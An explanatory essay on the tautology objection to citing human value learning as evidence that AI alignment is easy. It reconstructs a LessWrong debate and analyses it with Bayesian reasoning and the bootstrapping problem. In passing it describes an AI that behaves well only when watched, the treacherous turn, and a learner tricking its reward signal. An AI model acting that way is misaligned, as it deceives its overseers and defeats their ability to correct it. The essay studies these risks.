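# The tautology objection to using human behaviour as evidence about what values an AI would learn

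## The argument from human values to AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of giving AI systems the values that people want them to have. Some researchers expect this to be fairly easy, partly because of how humans develop. People begin life with few identifiable values, learn for some years, and nearly always end up caring about their friends and children. If human learning produces decent values so dependably, these researchers argue, training an AI to have decent values should not be very hard. The tautology objection to this argument is that we infer both the aim of human learning and its result from the same human behaviour, so the two have to agree, and we learn nothing about AI from their agreement.

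The broader question behind this exchange is whether the way humans acquire their values is evidence about how hard it is to give an AI the values we want. A psychologist writing in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* remarks that humans have always faced an alignment problem, because every generation has to raise autonomous, intelligent beings who share its values but can also change or reject them. Most of the debate over what follows for AI took place in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk, and on its sister sites, so the main texts are blog posts and comment threads. Some of the contributors wrote quickly, and one later disowned what they had posted.

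### What an AI would have to learn

Developers shape a modern AI system's behaviour through training rather than writing its values in by hand. The system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, a very large array of numbers. During training, developers score the network's outputs and use an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, to adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a second model trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

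In their late 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose use "alignment" to mean the process of instilling our values into an AI. In a passage that Mikhail Samin quotes in *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, they distinguish alignment from control in the strict sense, which people might lose simply because an AI thinks faster than they can supervise it. An aligned AI would still want the right things if that happened.

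Knowing what the right things are is different from wanting them, so an AI might predict very accurately what people would approve of and still pursue something else. The critique *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* predicts that an AI will easily work out what we wanted, but will care about things that match our wishes in training and diverge from them once conditions change.

Whether they diverge depends on generalisation, which means how a learner behaves in situations unlike those it was trained in. Pope's example is an AI that behaves well wherever people can check on it but may not behave well where they can't. Belrose, answering critics on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats generalisation as most of the question. In her view, saying that an AI has "internalised" a goal means that it will keep pursuing the goal in new situations.

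Two more terms let us state the optimists' argument exactly. *Target values* are the values a learning process aims at, by whatever standard is used to define the aim. *Achieved values* are the values the learner ends up with. A developer who wants an honest assistant can write down "honesty" as the target before training and test afterwards whether the assistant lies, but nobody wrote down a target for human learning.

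### How humans come by their values

Two processes shaped human values at very different speeds. Over many generations, natural selection spread genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, the success of an individual's genes in later generations, including copies carried by relatives. Within a single lifetime, a brain rewires itself in response to experience. Selection acts on the genes that lay out the brain and its learning rules, but it does not pass on what a brain has learned. A woman's grandchildren do not inherit her fondness for her village or her skill at weaving, and have to acquire their own from their surroundings.

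The innate reward system connects the two processes. It consists of inborn brain circuits that reinforce some behaviour and discourage other behaviour during a person's life. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, roughly divides the brain into a "Learning Subsystem" and a "Steering Subsystem". The Learning Subsystem includes the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and starts out more or less random. The Steering Subsystem is chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, and its circuits are specified by genes. It makes food rewarding to a hungry person and makes pain unpleasant. Byrnes compares it to the reward function in reinforcement learning, the formula that scores an artificial learner's most recent behaviour. He also thinks that some of the Steering Subsystem's drives contribute to compassion, friendship and spite.

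A sweet tooth shows how genes, reward and learning interact. Genes can build a receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to a reward circuit, but they cannot specify a love of one particular bakery, because the child forms a concept of that bakery only after going there. The child learns to love the bakery because eating sugar there activates the reward circuit.

### The optimists' premises

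Pope developed the argument with several people over about a year and a half. In July 2022, he and fellow alignment researcher Alex Turner urged colleagues to treat humans as the best available evidence on how minds acquire values. In September 2023, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (Belrose, 2023) drew on human reward systems to argue against a moratorium on AI research. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope won a $50,000 first prize that month from the funder Open Philanthropy for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly outrun its good behaviour. *AI is easy to control* followed at the end of the year.

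The fullest statement about the reward system appears in *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, by the LessWrong user Noosphere89. It apparently dates from October 2023, since the latest messages quoted in it are from the 14th of that month. Its title now includes a note that the author does not endorse this version and will upload a new one. Its premises still matter because critics aimed the tautology objection at this text.

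The argument starts from the claim that AI training should be compared with learning within a single lifetime rather than with evolution. Turner and Pope reasoned that human values form reliably inside individual brains, so there must be an explanation for them there. Natural selection for kindness may explain why the brain mechanisms behind it exist, but it does not explain how they work, which a developer needs to know. Their example came from a long-standing puzzle in alignment theory about how to specify an AI that wants to fill the world with actual diamonds rather than get a sensor to report them. Theorists had approached the puzzle using idealised mathematical agents. Turner and Pope pointed out that some people already care about diamonds, so at least one existing process produces minds that care about real objects. They also expected the first generally intelligent AIs to acquire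 values in a way much closer to human learning than to anything in the idealised models.

Pessimists draw a different lesson from the comparison with evolution, citing contraception as a sign that evolution failed to pass on its "goal". Noosphere89 uses Pope's distinction between the two levels to reject that reading, and treats each human generation as a new training run.

Noosphere89 also argues that the genetic priors behind human values are weak. A *prior* here is a bias that a learner has before it learns anything. To hard-code a value such as loyalty to one's friends, the genes would need access to the concept "friend" in the brain's learned picture of the world, which they lack. They can only specify fairly simple properties, so the complexity of adult values must come mostly from learning. If that is right, developers don't need to spell out human values in detail either, and can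 rely mostly on training.

In an exchange with Noosphere89 on X, David Xu argued that genes encode fairly strong priors. He also appealed to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, and took it to imply that good training data does not by itself constrain what a mind wants. Noosphere89 answered that the thesis concerns the space of all possible minds, and that even a weak prior rules out most of that space. Xu agreed that something close to this was probably the source of their disagreement.

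The argument gets its force from the premise that the human reward system reliably produces certain values. Noosphere89 calls the values it imprints "ridiculously reliable" because almost everyone has empathy for friends and acquaintances, has parental instincts, and wants revenge on those who harm them. On this account, exceptions are rare and usually mild. Even obesity, which might look like a breakdown of the system in a world of cheap food, counts as a surprisingly small failure in a system that otherwise keeps people alive. Belrose had named the same tendencies a month earlier. She imagined an anthropologist observing humans 100,000 years ago, who would have noticed empathy, parenting and revenge, and might have predicted, correctly, that they would last because ingrained reward systems produce them.

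Pope and Belrose make a more guarded version of the argument in their joint essay. In a passage quoted by Byrnes (2023) in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, they say that adults bring up children by offering role models and by giving rewards and punishments that suit the child's inborn drives. These tools are crude and influence the brain's learning from outside, yet most people absorb their culture's values and turn out reasonably pro-social. Pope and Belrose grant that the results are far from perfect, that many people behave selfishly when they can get away with it, and that children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents ask out of rebelliousness. They argue that if such poor tools work this well, much better tools should work better.

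The two versions have different targets. Noosphere89 credits the reward system, and the target is whatever that system promotes. Pope and Belrose give parents and society a large role, and the target is the set of values that a culture tries to pass on. Byrnes complains that their essay mixes two explanations, one in which inborn drives make people want to fit in and one in which adults shape children. He leans towards the inborn drives.

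Pope and Belrose rely on an analogy to extend the argument from people to AIs: "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Byrnes replied that he was not sure what this sentence meant, even for today's language models. In the discussion under his post, Belrose explained that developers directly update the AI's neural circuitry, using what she calls white box methods. In computer security, where the term comes from, a white box is a system whose inner workings an analyst can observe. Belrose added that people can also manipulate everything inside a neural network, which they cannot do with a human or animal brain.

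On this view, developers have the same role as the human reward system but better tools. They choose everything the AI sees, and they can reset its memory and repeat an experiment, whereas a psychologist's subject would remember the first attempt. Belrose adds that they can interrupt a line of reasoning or return the AI to an earlier state. Noosphere89's method for alignment follows the analogy closely. Developers start with a weak prior over goals, fit a model to human preferences, and run gradient descent against that model until the outcome is acceptable.

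In the comments under Noosphere89's post, Byrnes tried to spell out how training would transfer human values to an AI, posing the steps as a question and not endorsing them. On this account, the innate reward system is simple, and human feedback supplies tens of thousands of samples of what that system would do in various circumstances. The network implicitly learns the pattern behind these samples. The pattern then continues to hold in circumstances far from the samples, for instance after the AI has invented a technology that transforms society. The analogy with human upbringing is supposed to make this final step, a claim about generalisation, believable.

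Pope and Belrose also argue, in a passage that Samin quotes, that a society's basic values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in the society shares and understands them. Science can grow more complex with each generation because specialists divide it among themselves, but every child has to learn morality within a few years. They conclude that an AI should be able to learn morality early, before it becomes powerful, and that it will then want to help people keep it moral as its powers grow. They also expect each generation of controllable AIs to help control the next.

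### The success argument and the existence argument

Two different conclusions can follow from these premises. The *success argument* treats human learning as a trial with a known result. Human learning was aimed at certain values and people acquired them, so hitting a target with AI training is likely to be easy too. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Noosphere89's commenters quote a figure of more than 99.99999% for the chance of a friendly AI, though one notes that the author had by then claimed to have removed the extra nines. Reaching any such number requires knowing both the target values and the values achieved and finding that they agree, and the tautology objection is directed at that comparison.

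The weaker *existence argument* is that some process produces minds that care about others, so researchers can study that process and perhaps adapt it, much as the builders of the first aeroplanes learned from birds. Turner and Pope made only this argument. They expressly declined to infer that alignment will work for slightly superhuman AI from the fact that it "works well" for people and dogs. Byrnes pursues the same idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, where he takes human social and moral drives as a possible starting point for AI design and calls writing the code that would produce good motives an unsolved problem. The argument relies only on people having these values, whether or not human learning was ever directed at them.

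## The objection as it was made

### Two short versions from 2022

Two LessWrong users made the objection in a few lines each in 2022, about a year before the exchange that produced its fullest statement. The first commented on a post in which Pope argued that evolution is a bad analogy for how an AI would acquire its goals. The commenter asked what the "outer optimization target" of human learning, meaning its target values, is supposed to be.

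The commenter could think of two candidates for the target of human learning. One was whatever people learn from their surroundings, including other people. In that case human values are "what humans learned by definition", and observing that humans learned them "doesn't tell us anything". The other was the values that parents and society try to teach. This target can be stated independently of what the child ends up valuing, because a parent can say beforehand what she wants her child to care about. But the commenter did not know how often such teaching succeeds, and noted that values seem to be changing noticeably. Societies have also had a very long time to try out teaching methods on learners who hardly changed, whereas AI developers have had far less practice and their systems change all the time. Someone replied with a target drawn from evolutionary history, but conceded that the target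 of human learning is "kind of indeterminate".

The other early version came from Charlie Steiner. Someone had asked on LessWrong how culture and evolution made humans care about each other, and whether AI developers could do the same. The questioner would trust most people, perhaps 50 to 95%, not to press a button that killed all humans, even if pressing it brought them some large benefit. Several people who answered took it for granted that caring about each other was the goal, and argued about how well humans meet it. One pointed out that if half of all people would press the button, ten out of twenty AIs no more trustworthy than people would press it too. Another thought that our treatment of animals was the better comparison, and that we treat them badly.

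Steiner asked instead why the questioner had picked caring about each other as something that culture and evolution were trying to do. Steiner thought the questioner had picked it because humans value it, and called this "painting the target around the bullet-hole". The phrase alludes to the story of a marksman who fires at a barn, paints a bullseye around the holes and claims to be a sharpshooter. Steiner thought it quite common for people to make this mistake by noticing that evolution produced creatures who like beauty and friendship, and concluding that evolution must have been doing something right to come up with such great ideas.

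The commenter's objection was about the meaning of "human values", whereas Steiner's was about choosing the target after seeing the result. The marksman could have painted the bullseye before shooting, and a biologist could in principle write down what human learning ought to produce before looking at what people care about. Steiner's version therefore allows human development to count as evidence, provided that someone can actually do this.

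### The argument with Noosphere89

The longer version began in a dispute about how confident anyone could be that an AI would be friendly. In the discussion under *Arguments for optimism on AI Alignment*, a commenter asked Noosphere89 to explain a figure with many nines in it. Noosphere89 answered that the human reward system had been instilling the same values for at least 10,000 years, and that over 95% of humans share them.

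The commenter agreed that people usually behave well, but only in conditions they are used to, where behaving well is mostly to their advantage. In the commenter's view, nothing guarantees that they would act, or even feel, the same way in very different conditions. The commenter then stated the premise that the rest of the objection depends on: "we don't observe human values; we observe human behaviour."

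An obvious answer is that people can introspect and report what they care about. The commenter replied that a person's sense of truly caring about something may be wrong, because the caring may depend on circumstances without the person realising it. The commenter added that asking people how they would behave in an extreme situation doesn't help much, because they answer from an ordinary one. These replies show that introspection can mislead us, but not that it is worthless, so the premise is better read as saying that we infer human values mostly from behaviour and have no direct way to check the inference.

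### Tricking the reward system

Noosphere89 then claimed that humans had generalised correctly to having human values and hadn't just tricked their reward systems. A learner tricks its reward system when it gets the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. For example, a robot that earns points whenever its camera sees a clean floor might learn to cover the camera. The commenter replied, "Humans trick their reward systems as much as humans trick their reward systems."

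The commenter defended this with a thought experiment in which people constantly trick their reward systems on a large scale. Anyone who inferred human values from human actions would count the tricking among those actions and conclude that people value whatever it gets them. They would then find that people's behaviour matches the inferred values perfectly. An optimist in that world could claim that humans had generalised correctly, with as much justification as Noosphere89 had in ours.

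Diet drinks are a real example. Someone who drinks one gets the sweet taste without the sugar. We could say that she has bypassed a mechanism that exists to make her seek calories, or that she likes diet drinks and is getting what she wants. Her behaviour fits both descriptions equally well, and choosing between them requires knowing what the taste for sweetness was for.

The commenter, rather than Noosphere89, brought up the most obvious counterexample, drug addiction. Most people would say that an addict is tricking their own reward system. An optimist can answer that addicts are a small minority, but this answer lets the majority decide what counts as human values, so the majority can't fail by that standard. Any evidence of failure would have to be abnormal behaviour, which is unusual by definition. Someone who won't accept that alignment is hard until they see most people do something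 unusual is therefore asking for something impossible.

In another reply, someone tried to find a standard in human reflection, arguing that people can think about what their values ought to be, can try an artificial pleasure and decide against it, and don't commit to tricking their reward systems forever. The commenter answered that people don't have that option, because heroin tends to destroy its users, and that many people, though not all, would accept a guaranteed 80-year high followed by a painless death. On this account, we only call something tricking one's reward system when it is self-destructive, and such cases are rare for that reason. Smaller cases would appear as a gap between what people say they want and what they choose, which we do see.

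The 80-year high is a guess about what people would do, and the commenter offered no data for it. The remark about the gap is more interesting because it departs from the tautology objection. If the standard is what people say they ought to value, their behaviour can match it or fall short, so the comparison isn't circular. Their behaviour often falls short, which is evidence about human learning that doesn't especially favour the optimists.

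### "Correctly compared to what?"

Noosphere89 accepted part of the criticism, admitted having "accidentally made a tautology", and rewrote the claim. The new version said that humans had generalised correctly from limited examples of things like empathy for their own group, with empathy as a placeholder for almost any value. The commenter did not think the tautology was an accident, and asked "correctly compared to what?"

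The question follows from the commenter's earlier point about the word "misgeneralization". The word suggests that there is a natural, correct way to extend what one has learned to new situations, and that learners will follow it unless something goes wrong. The commenter saw no reason to believe this. A girl whose parents praise her for sharing toys with her brother might learn to share with everyone, with her family, or when an adult is in the room. All of these fit the praise she has received, so calling one of them correct requires a standard from outside the examples. When people train an AI, that standard is what they want the AI to do. Noosphere89 seemed to judge human learning by what most people do, a standard that most people were bound to meet.

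The placeholder does not solve this. Noosphere89 introduced it to make a further claim, that a reward system could instil almost any value and ours happens to instil empathy. If true, this would matter a great deal for AI, because developers want to choose an AI's values. But humans all have roughly the same inborn reward system, so we cannot learn from watching them whether a very different one would instil very different values just as reliably. And as long as the placeholder is unspecified, whatever people turn out to care about can fill it.

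Noosphere89 then argued that weak genetic priors and the innate reward system together settle a person's values by the age of about 25, and that this account avoids the circularity of an argument from behaviour because it is about brains. The commenter replied that this was the same error again, because knowing that a system tends to produce certain values doesn't tell us that the system was aiming at them.

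The commenter compared this to a magician who asks you to pick a card, looks at it, and then announces that it is the card you were supposed to pick. Nothing has happened that needs explaining, and a detailed account of the magician's technique would not change your mind. You would be impressed if the magician had written down the name of the card and sealed it in an envelope before you chose. Likewise, a description of how the reward system works helps the optimists only if we can read the system's aim from it without first looking at how people turn out. The commenter later reduced the argument to a formula, f(x) == f(x), and said that no conclusion about alignment follows from it.

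### Four kinds of trait

The commenter also asked whether any pattern of human traits would have led Noosphere89 to say that human learning had failed. The commenter sorted traits into four kinds, by whether they are common and whether they are good, and described how an optimist would treat each kind.

| Kind of trait | Example | How the optimist counts it |
|---|---|---|
| Common and good | Empathy | Correct generalisation |
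| Uncommon and bad | Psychopathy | Mostly correct generalisation, since few people have the trait |
| Uncommon and good | Boundless compassion | No failure, since the target was only ever what is common among humans |
| Common and bad | Selfishness, laziness, rudeness | Not really bad all things considered, or mild enough to count as part of normal human values |

The optimist can count every kind as a success only by changing the standard. Psychopathy counts as an error because it is morally bad. By the same moral standard, the rarity of boundless compassion would be a much larger error, since nearly everybody falls short of it. The optimist avoids this conclusion by switching to a statistical standard, on which the target is whatever most people are like, including their selfishness.

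If we apply a moral standard throughout, human learning has a mixed but informative record. It produces empathy and mostly avoids psychopathy, but it also produces selfishness and fails to produce boundless compassion. If we instead apply a statistical standard throughout, empathy and selfishness count as successes simply because they are common, while psychopathy and boundless compassion count as deviations because they are rare. The optimist's score is then perfect but uninformative, since any common trait would count as a success.

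The commenter's model of the optimist's reasoning is mostly fair to Noosphere89, whose post does play down the exceptions, including obesity. The post doesn't mention boundless compassion, so the commenter had to add that part. Noosphere89 did not address the four cases one by one, and instead returned to the mechanism in the brain.

The commenter concluded that a claim which treats all of these combinations as success "rules out almost nothing". But the claim does rule out something, because the definition of "common" doesn't settle how common a trait is. If a third of all people were psychopaths, nobody could say that over 95% of humans share the same basic values. The commenter accepted that several facts about humans could have been different. For example, people might have varied more from one another or needed more outside pressure to behave well. But the commenter didn't think these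 facts bear on alignment.

The 95% figure, for which Noosphere89 gave no source, may be roughly right. If so, it shows that human learning gives similar results in different people. Such consistency is useful, because a developer whose training method gives the same values every time can study those values and adjust the method. But we can't say whether a consistent method is also accurate until we know which values it was meant to produce.

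### Definition and selection

The thread mixes two different arguments. All of the cases so far rely on a *definitional* argument that if we infer human values from what most people do, then most people will act according to those values. The other is a historical *selection* argument that societies where common behaviour is ruinous do not last.

The commenter needed the selection argument because Noosphere89 had offered a standard that doesn't depend on what most people do. Noosphere89 argued that people very rarely carry out a treacherous turn, which means behaving well while weak and pursuing different goals once strong enough to do so safely. The example was an imagined person who seems empathetic for 25 years to get along with their parents, then starts killing members of their own group. We can recognise this as a failure however many people do it, so the definitional argument can't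 explain why its rarity should be uninformative.

The commenter argued that we were never likely to see behaviour that is both common and universally horrifying. If the behaviour harmed a culture, selection would remove it, perhaps along with the culture. If it helped the culture, it would spread, and people would stop being horrified by it. If it made little difference either way, people would still stop being horrified eventually, because condemning things has drawbacks and in this case brings no benefit. The commenter expected this last change to take a fair bit longer.

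The commenter illustrated the argument with a button that lets you take over the world, but only if you first pretend to be lovely for 25 years. Some people would press it, but by no means all. The commenter argued that the others find the idea treacherous because actions of this kind have not, over a long period, led to cultures that win, and that if they had, most people would be willing to press the button and would think it right.

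Selection would also act on institutions. If human values generalised badly, the societies that survived would be those that had adapted, through social norms, implicit threats of violence and courts. People in those societies would get used to whatever level of good behaviour was achievable and call it correct. Our own societies have all three, so when we see people behaving decently, we can't tell how much of it comes from what they learned to value and how much from the pressure around them. This seems to me the most useful part of the selection argument, because it gives a definite alternative explanation for the behaviour that the optimists rely on.

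Other parts of the argument are weaker. The commenter made a claim about history but offered no historical evidence. It is also doubtful that people stop condemning whatever is common. People still complain about selfishness and rudeness, the commenter's own examples of common traits. Most adults lie and teach their children not to. Slavery partly fits the argument, since many societies practised it for centuries and regarded it as normal. But many people came to condemn slavery while it was still widespread and profitable, and the argument does not explain why.

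If people can turn against behaviour that is common and useful to their society, they have standards that don't simply follow what everyone does. The commenter could not think of a plausible world in which correct generalisation would seem hard to its inhabitants. That goes too far, because religious traditions that regard all people as sinners describe our own world in much that way.

The two arguments also apply to different opponents. The definitional argument is certain, but it works only against someone who defines the target by majority behaviour. The selection argument also works against someone whose target is a fixed standard that a society must meet to survive, but it is only as strong as the historical evidence for it. Neither argument implies that people will inevitably meet a standard such as "never lie", and they often don't.

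### The anthropic-shadow reply

Noosphere89 objected that the selection argument was probably a case of *anthropic shadow*. This is the idea that observers cannot learn much about the danger of past catastrophes from having survived them, because otherwise they would not be there to observe anything.

Suppose a civilisation has survived a hazard and is considering two hypotheses. On the first, 90% of civilisations survive the hazard, and on the second only 10% do. By ordinary probabilistic reasoning, surviving favours the first hypothesis by nine to one. Someone who believes in the anthropic shadow will say that survivors always find that they have survived, whichever hypothesis is true, so survival favours neither hypothesis.

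Noosphere89 cited posts by Jessica Taylor and Christopher King against this way of reasoning. King calls the anthropic shadow "reflectively inconsistent", which roughly means that someone planning ahead would not want their future self to reason that way. In our example, a person placing bets before the hazard would want the survivors to bet on the safer hypothesis. Taylor argues that the anthropic shadow gets no support either from the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as though you were picked at random from some group of observers. Noosphere89 concluded that we can treat surprisingly good human behaviour as evidence in the normal way.

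The commenter denied reasoning anthropically "in any non-trivial sense". They claimed only that we shouldn't expect to observe situations that almost never occur. By this reasoning, we don't observe widespread ruinous behaviour because it hardly ever arises or lasts, and this would be true whether or not our existence depended on its absence.

I think the commenter is right about the main point. Aliens studying the societies that exist on Earth today would not depend on human behaviour for their survival, so no anthropic shadow would affect them. They would still find very few societies in which ruinous behaviour is common, because such societies tend to collapse or change. Human learning might reliably produce good values, or it might produce mediocre values that institutions keep in check, and the aliens would expect to see the same societies either way. So even if Taylor and King are right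 that survivors should update normally, doing so would leave the aliens about where they started.

However, Noosphere89 had some reason to raise the issue. The commenter had written that if correct generalisation were so hard that humans couldn't persist over many generations, "we wouldn't be here". This sounds like an appeal to anthropic shadow, and if Taylor and King are right, that appeal is a mistake. Lasting human societies would be very unlikely if human learning were that unreliable, so their existence is evidence that it isn't.

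But this doesn't help the optimists much, because pessimists about AI don't need to claim that human learning is so bad that societies can't last. They worry that a mind may behave well while others can constrain it and behave differently once they can't. Stable societies of people who constrain one another are compatible with that worry. To call human behaviour "surprisingly good", as Noosphere89 did, we would need some idea of how people would behave if their learning had gone wrong and their societies had survived anyway. Noosphere89 did not provide one.

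## What follows when both readings come from one source

### The formula

The commenter claimed that an argument of the form "f(x) == f(x), therefore y" is logically invalid, where "==" tests whether two things are the same. Here x is human behaviour, f is whatever method we use to infer values from behaviour, and y is the conclusion that alignment is likely to be easy. An optimist uses the method once to find the target values and again to find the achieved values, sees that the two results agree, and concludes y.

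An argument is valid when no possible situation makes its premises true and its conclusion false. The premise f(x) == f(x) is true in every possible situation, because anything is the same as itself. If the argument were valid, y would have to be true in every possible situation too, like the claim that seven is either odd or not odd. But we can describe one world in which engineers give AIs good values at the first attempt and another in which they fail for decades, and human behaviour matches itself in both.

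An optimist could make the argument valid by adding the premise that alignment is easy if the target values match the achieved values. But when the match is guaranteed, that condition is always met, so the premise amounts to saying that alignment is easy, which is what the optimist was trying to show.

Invalidity alone is a weak objection, because most good arguments from evidence are invalid in this strict sense. If it has rained in London every April for thirty years, we have an excellent reason to expect rain there next April, even though it doesn't strictly follow. Noosphere89 was also arguing from evidence, so to defeat the argument, the commenter needs the stronger claim that f(x) == f(x) doesn't even make y more probable. That claim is also true, because an observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false, and a tautology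 is certain either way.

When the target and the achieved values are both read from human behaviour, their agreement is trivial only if we read the same behaviour in the same way both times. Human behaviour covers many things, so the two readings can differ. For example, we could take the target from what mothers tell their sons and the achieved values from what the sons do at thirty, and these might well disagree. Noosphere89 instead used what nearly everyone does as both the standard and the result, which made the agreement trivial.

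### The reply

Noosphere89 answered that behaviour was only part of the evidence and that the rest came from machine learning and studies of the human brain, so the argument had the form "f(x) == f(y), therefore z". Here y is a second body of evidence and z is the conclusion, whereas y was the conclusion in the commenter's formula.

The reply is logically sound, since f(x) == f(y) can be false and so might be informative. But Noosphere89 did not say which results y consisted of, or what target they pointed to. In algebra, y can equal x, and the same can happen with evidence. Suppose a neuroscientist finds a brain circuit that is active when people comfort their friends, and names it the empathy circuit. An optimist who then cites the circuit as proof that the brain aims at empathy has still taken the target from behaviour, because the circuit was named for the behaviour.

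To break the circle, we have to say what y is, and y must be something that could have failed to match x. Suppose a biologist could study an animal's genes without knowing its species, and work out that its reward circuits favour hoarding food over sharing it. If the animal turned out to share its food generously, the biologist would have found a mismatch. Because that result was possible, a match would be informative.

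Noosphere89 mentioned two kinds of evidence, machine learning experiments and brain studies. The experiments can show how often a training method hits a target that its developer chose, but not what target human learning had. Brain studies might show that, if someone can identify the target from the circuits. Inferring values from brain circuits would require a different method from inferring them from behaviour, so the reply should strictly have been f(x) == g(y). If researchers developed g, the method for brain circuits, by checking its results against behaviour, some of the circularity would remain.

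### Tautologies, circular arguments and unfalsifiable claims

In the thread, "tautology" refers to several faults that need different remedies. "Most people have the values that most people have" is a real tautology, and the only remedy is to replace it with a claim that might be false.

A circular argument uses its conclusion as a premise, or relies on a premise that we have no reason to accept unless we already accept the conclusion. One example is the argument that the reward system aimed at empathy and produced empathy, so it hit its target. This argument is valid, and its premises aren't tautologies, because the reward system might have aimed at something else or at nothing. But the only reason for thinking it aimed at empathy is that it produced empathy, which was the commenter's complaint about Noosphere89's story of the mechanism. The argument needs a separate reason to believe that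 the reward system aimed at empathy.

An unfalsifiable claim might be false, but no observation could show that it was. Someone might hold that each person's reward system aimed at exactly the values that person ended up with, so that a psychopath's aimed at psychopathy. This claim about brains could be mistaken, but its defender can adjust the supposed aim to fit any person. To make the claim testable, the defender would have to say in advance which values would not match the aim.

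Noosphere89's account of the reward system can at least be tested, which is a fair answer to the charge of tautology. Noosphere89 pointed out that the account would fail if removing the innate reward system made no difference, or if weak priors combined with learning didn't work. For example, it would be wrong if children born without working reward circuits grew up as empathetic as anyone else. But that discovery would be evidence only about what the reward system produces, and the success argument also needs a claim about the system's target.

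### How much a partly copied target is worth

So far the evidence for the target has been either a copy of the result or independent of it, but it can also be a mixture of the two. An example with invented numbers shows how much evidence a mixture provides.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 0.3 probability that alignment is easy. She finds an independent way to work out the target of human learning, and compares it with what people actually value. She expects a match with probability 0.9 if alignment is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the rival. For a match it is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5. She converts her 0.3 into odds of 3 to 7 and multiplies by 4.5, which gives odds of 13.5 to 7, or a probability of about 0.66.

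Now suppose she did not work out the whole target independently. The target consists of many separate values, and she compares one of them, picked at random, with what people care about. For a share c of the values, she copied the target from the result, so a match is guaranteed. For the rest, her check is as good as before. The probability of a match is c + 0.9(1 − c) if alignment is easy and c + 0.2(1 − c) if it is hard.

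| Share copied (c) | Chance of a match if alignment is easy | Chance of a match if it is hard | Likelihood ratio | Probability that alignment is easy, after a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

Circularity comes in degrees, and even partial copying can remove most of the evidence. A match with an independent target raises the researcher's probability by 0.36, but the increase is only 0.10 if she has copied half the target. A match with an independent target is strong evidence because it would be unlikely if alignment were hard. Copying half the values triples the chance of a match on that hypothesis, from 0.2 to 0.6.

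The commenter's position is the bottom row of the table. Noosphere89, who said that there was more evidence than behaviour, was in effect claiming that c is less than 1. Both could be nearly right, because at c = 0.9 the argument is not a tautology but we still learn almost nothing from it.

Copied values always match, so any mismatch must come from the independent part of the target. The probability of a mismatch is 0.1(1 − c) if alignment is easy and 0.8(1 − c) if it is hard, which gives a likelihood ratio of one to eight for any c below 1. After a mismatch, the researcher's probability that alignment is easy falls to about 0.05. Copying makes mismatches rarer but doesn't make them weaker evidence. So a researcher who isn't sure how much of her target she has copied should take a failure of human learning more seriously than an apparent success.

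The figures of 0.9 and 0.2 also depend on human learning being good evidence about AI training. If it is weak evidence, the two probabilities should be close together. With 0.6 and 0.5, for example, even a fully independent match has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2 and raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.34. The optimists need both an independent target and relevant similarities between human learning and AI training.

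### A fuel gauge checked against itself

Philosophers who study knowledge have a standard example of an investigation in which c equals 1, published by Jonathan Vogel in 2000. As Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*, a driver called Roxanne does not know whether her car's fuel gauge works. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. She does the same day after day, whatever the gauge reads, and eventually concludes from these matches that the gauge is reliable.

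Vogel meant the case as a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's gauge does work, so under reliabilism she is justified in believing its readings. Each later step seems to follow from beliefs she is entitled to hold, yet she has not checked anything. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that this problem, known as *bootstrapping*, also affects many other theories, because it arises whenever a theory lets us rely on a source before we have any reason to think it reliable.

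Roxanne gains nothing by reading the gauge more often, because each reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a thousand of them still multiply to 1. The researcher who copied only half of her target could gain from repeated comparisons. Five of them, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.58, would multiply to about 10 if they were independent. This matters for Noosphere89's remark that the reward system has been instilling the same values for at least 10,000 years. Those years provide many readings, but each has a ratio of 1 if we take both the target and the result from what people do.

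Titelbaum explains Roxanne's mistake by saying that she has set up a "no-lose investigation". In such an investigation, the investigator starts with no justification for believing the claim, knows that she will not end up with justification for rejecting it, and knows that she will end up with justification for believing it if it is true. In Titelbaum's words, "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." He argues that no correct theory of knowledge would allow a no-lose investigation, apart from some special cases such as those involving memory loss.

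He illustrates this with a king who has heard, from someone he knows to be unreliable, that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to spend the evening recounting his conquests, truthfully if the rumour is right and with convincing inventions if it isn't. The jester happens to be a seducer and tells only true stories. The king still learns nothing about whether the rumour is true, because he would have heard such stories either way.

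Probability theory supports Titelbaum's principle. In the invented example, the researcher can calculate how each possible result would change her probability before she makes a comparison. With a fully independent target, she has a 0.41 chance of seeing a match, which would raise her probability to 0.66, and a 0.59 chance of seeing a mismatch, which would lower it to 0.05. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 0.30, the same as her starting probability. This equality always holds for someone who updates consistently, so an investigation can raise her probability only if it could also lower it.

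Vogel had considered an explanation like Titelbaum's and offered a counterexample. The process by which I know that I am conscious could never lead me to conclude that I am not, but it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that whenever I am in a position to investigate my own consciousness, I am already justified in believing in it, so his first condition isn't met. The optimists cannot use the same defence, because nobody starts out knowing that human learning hit its target. If they define the target as whatever most people value, they also know in advance that they will never find a miss, so all three of Titelbaum's conditions are met.

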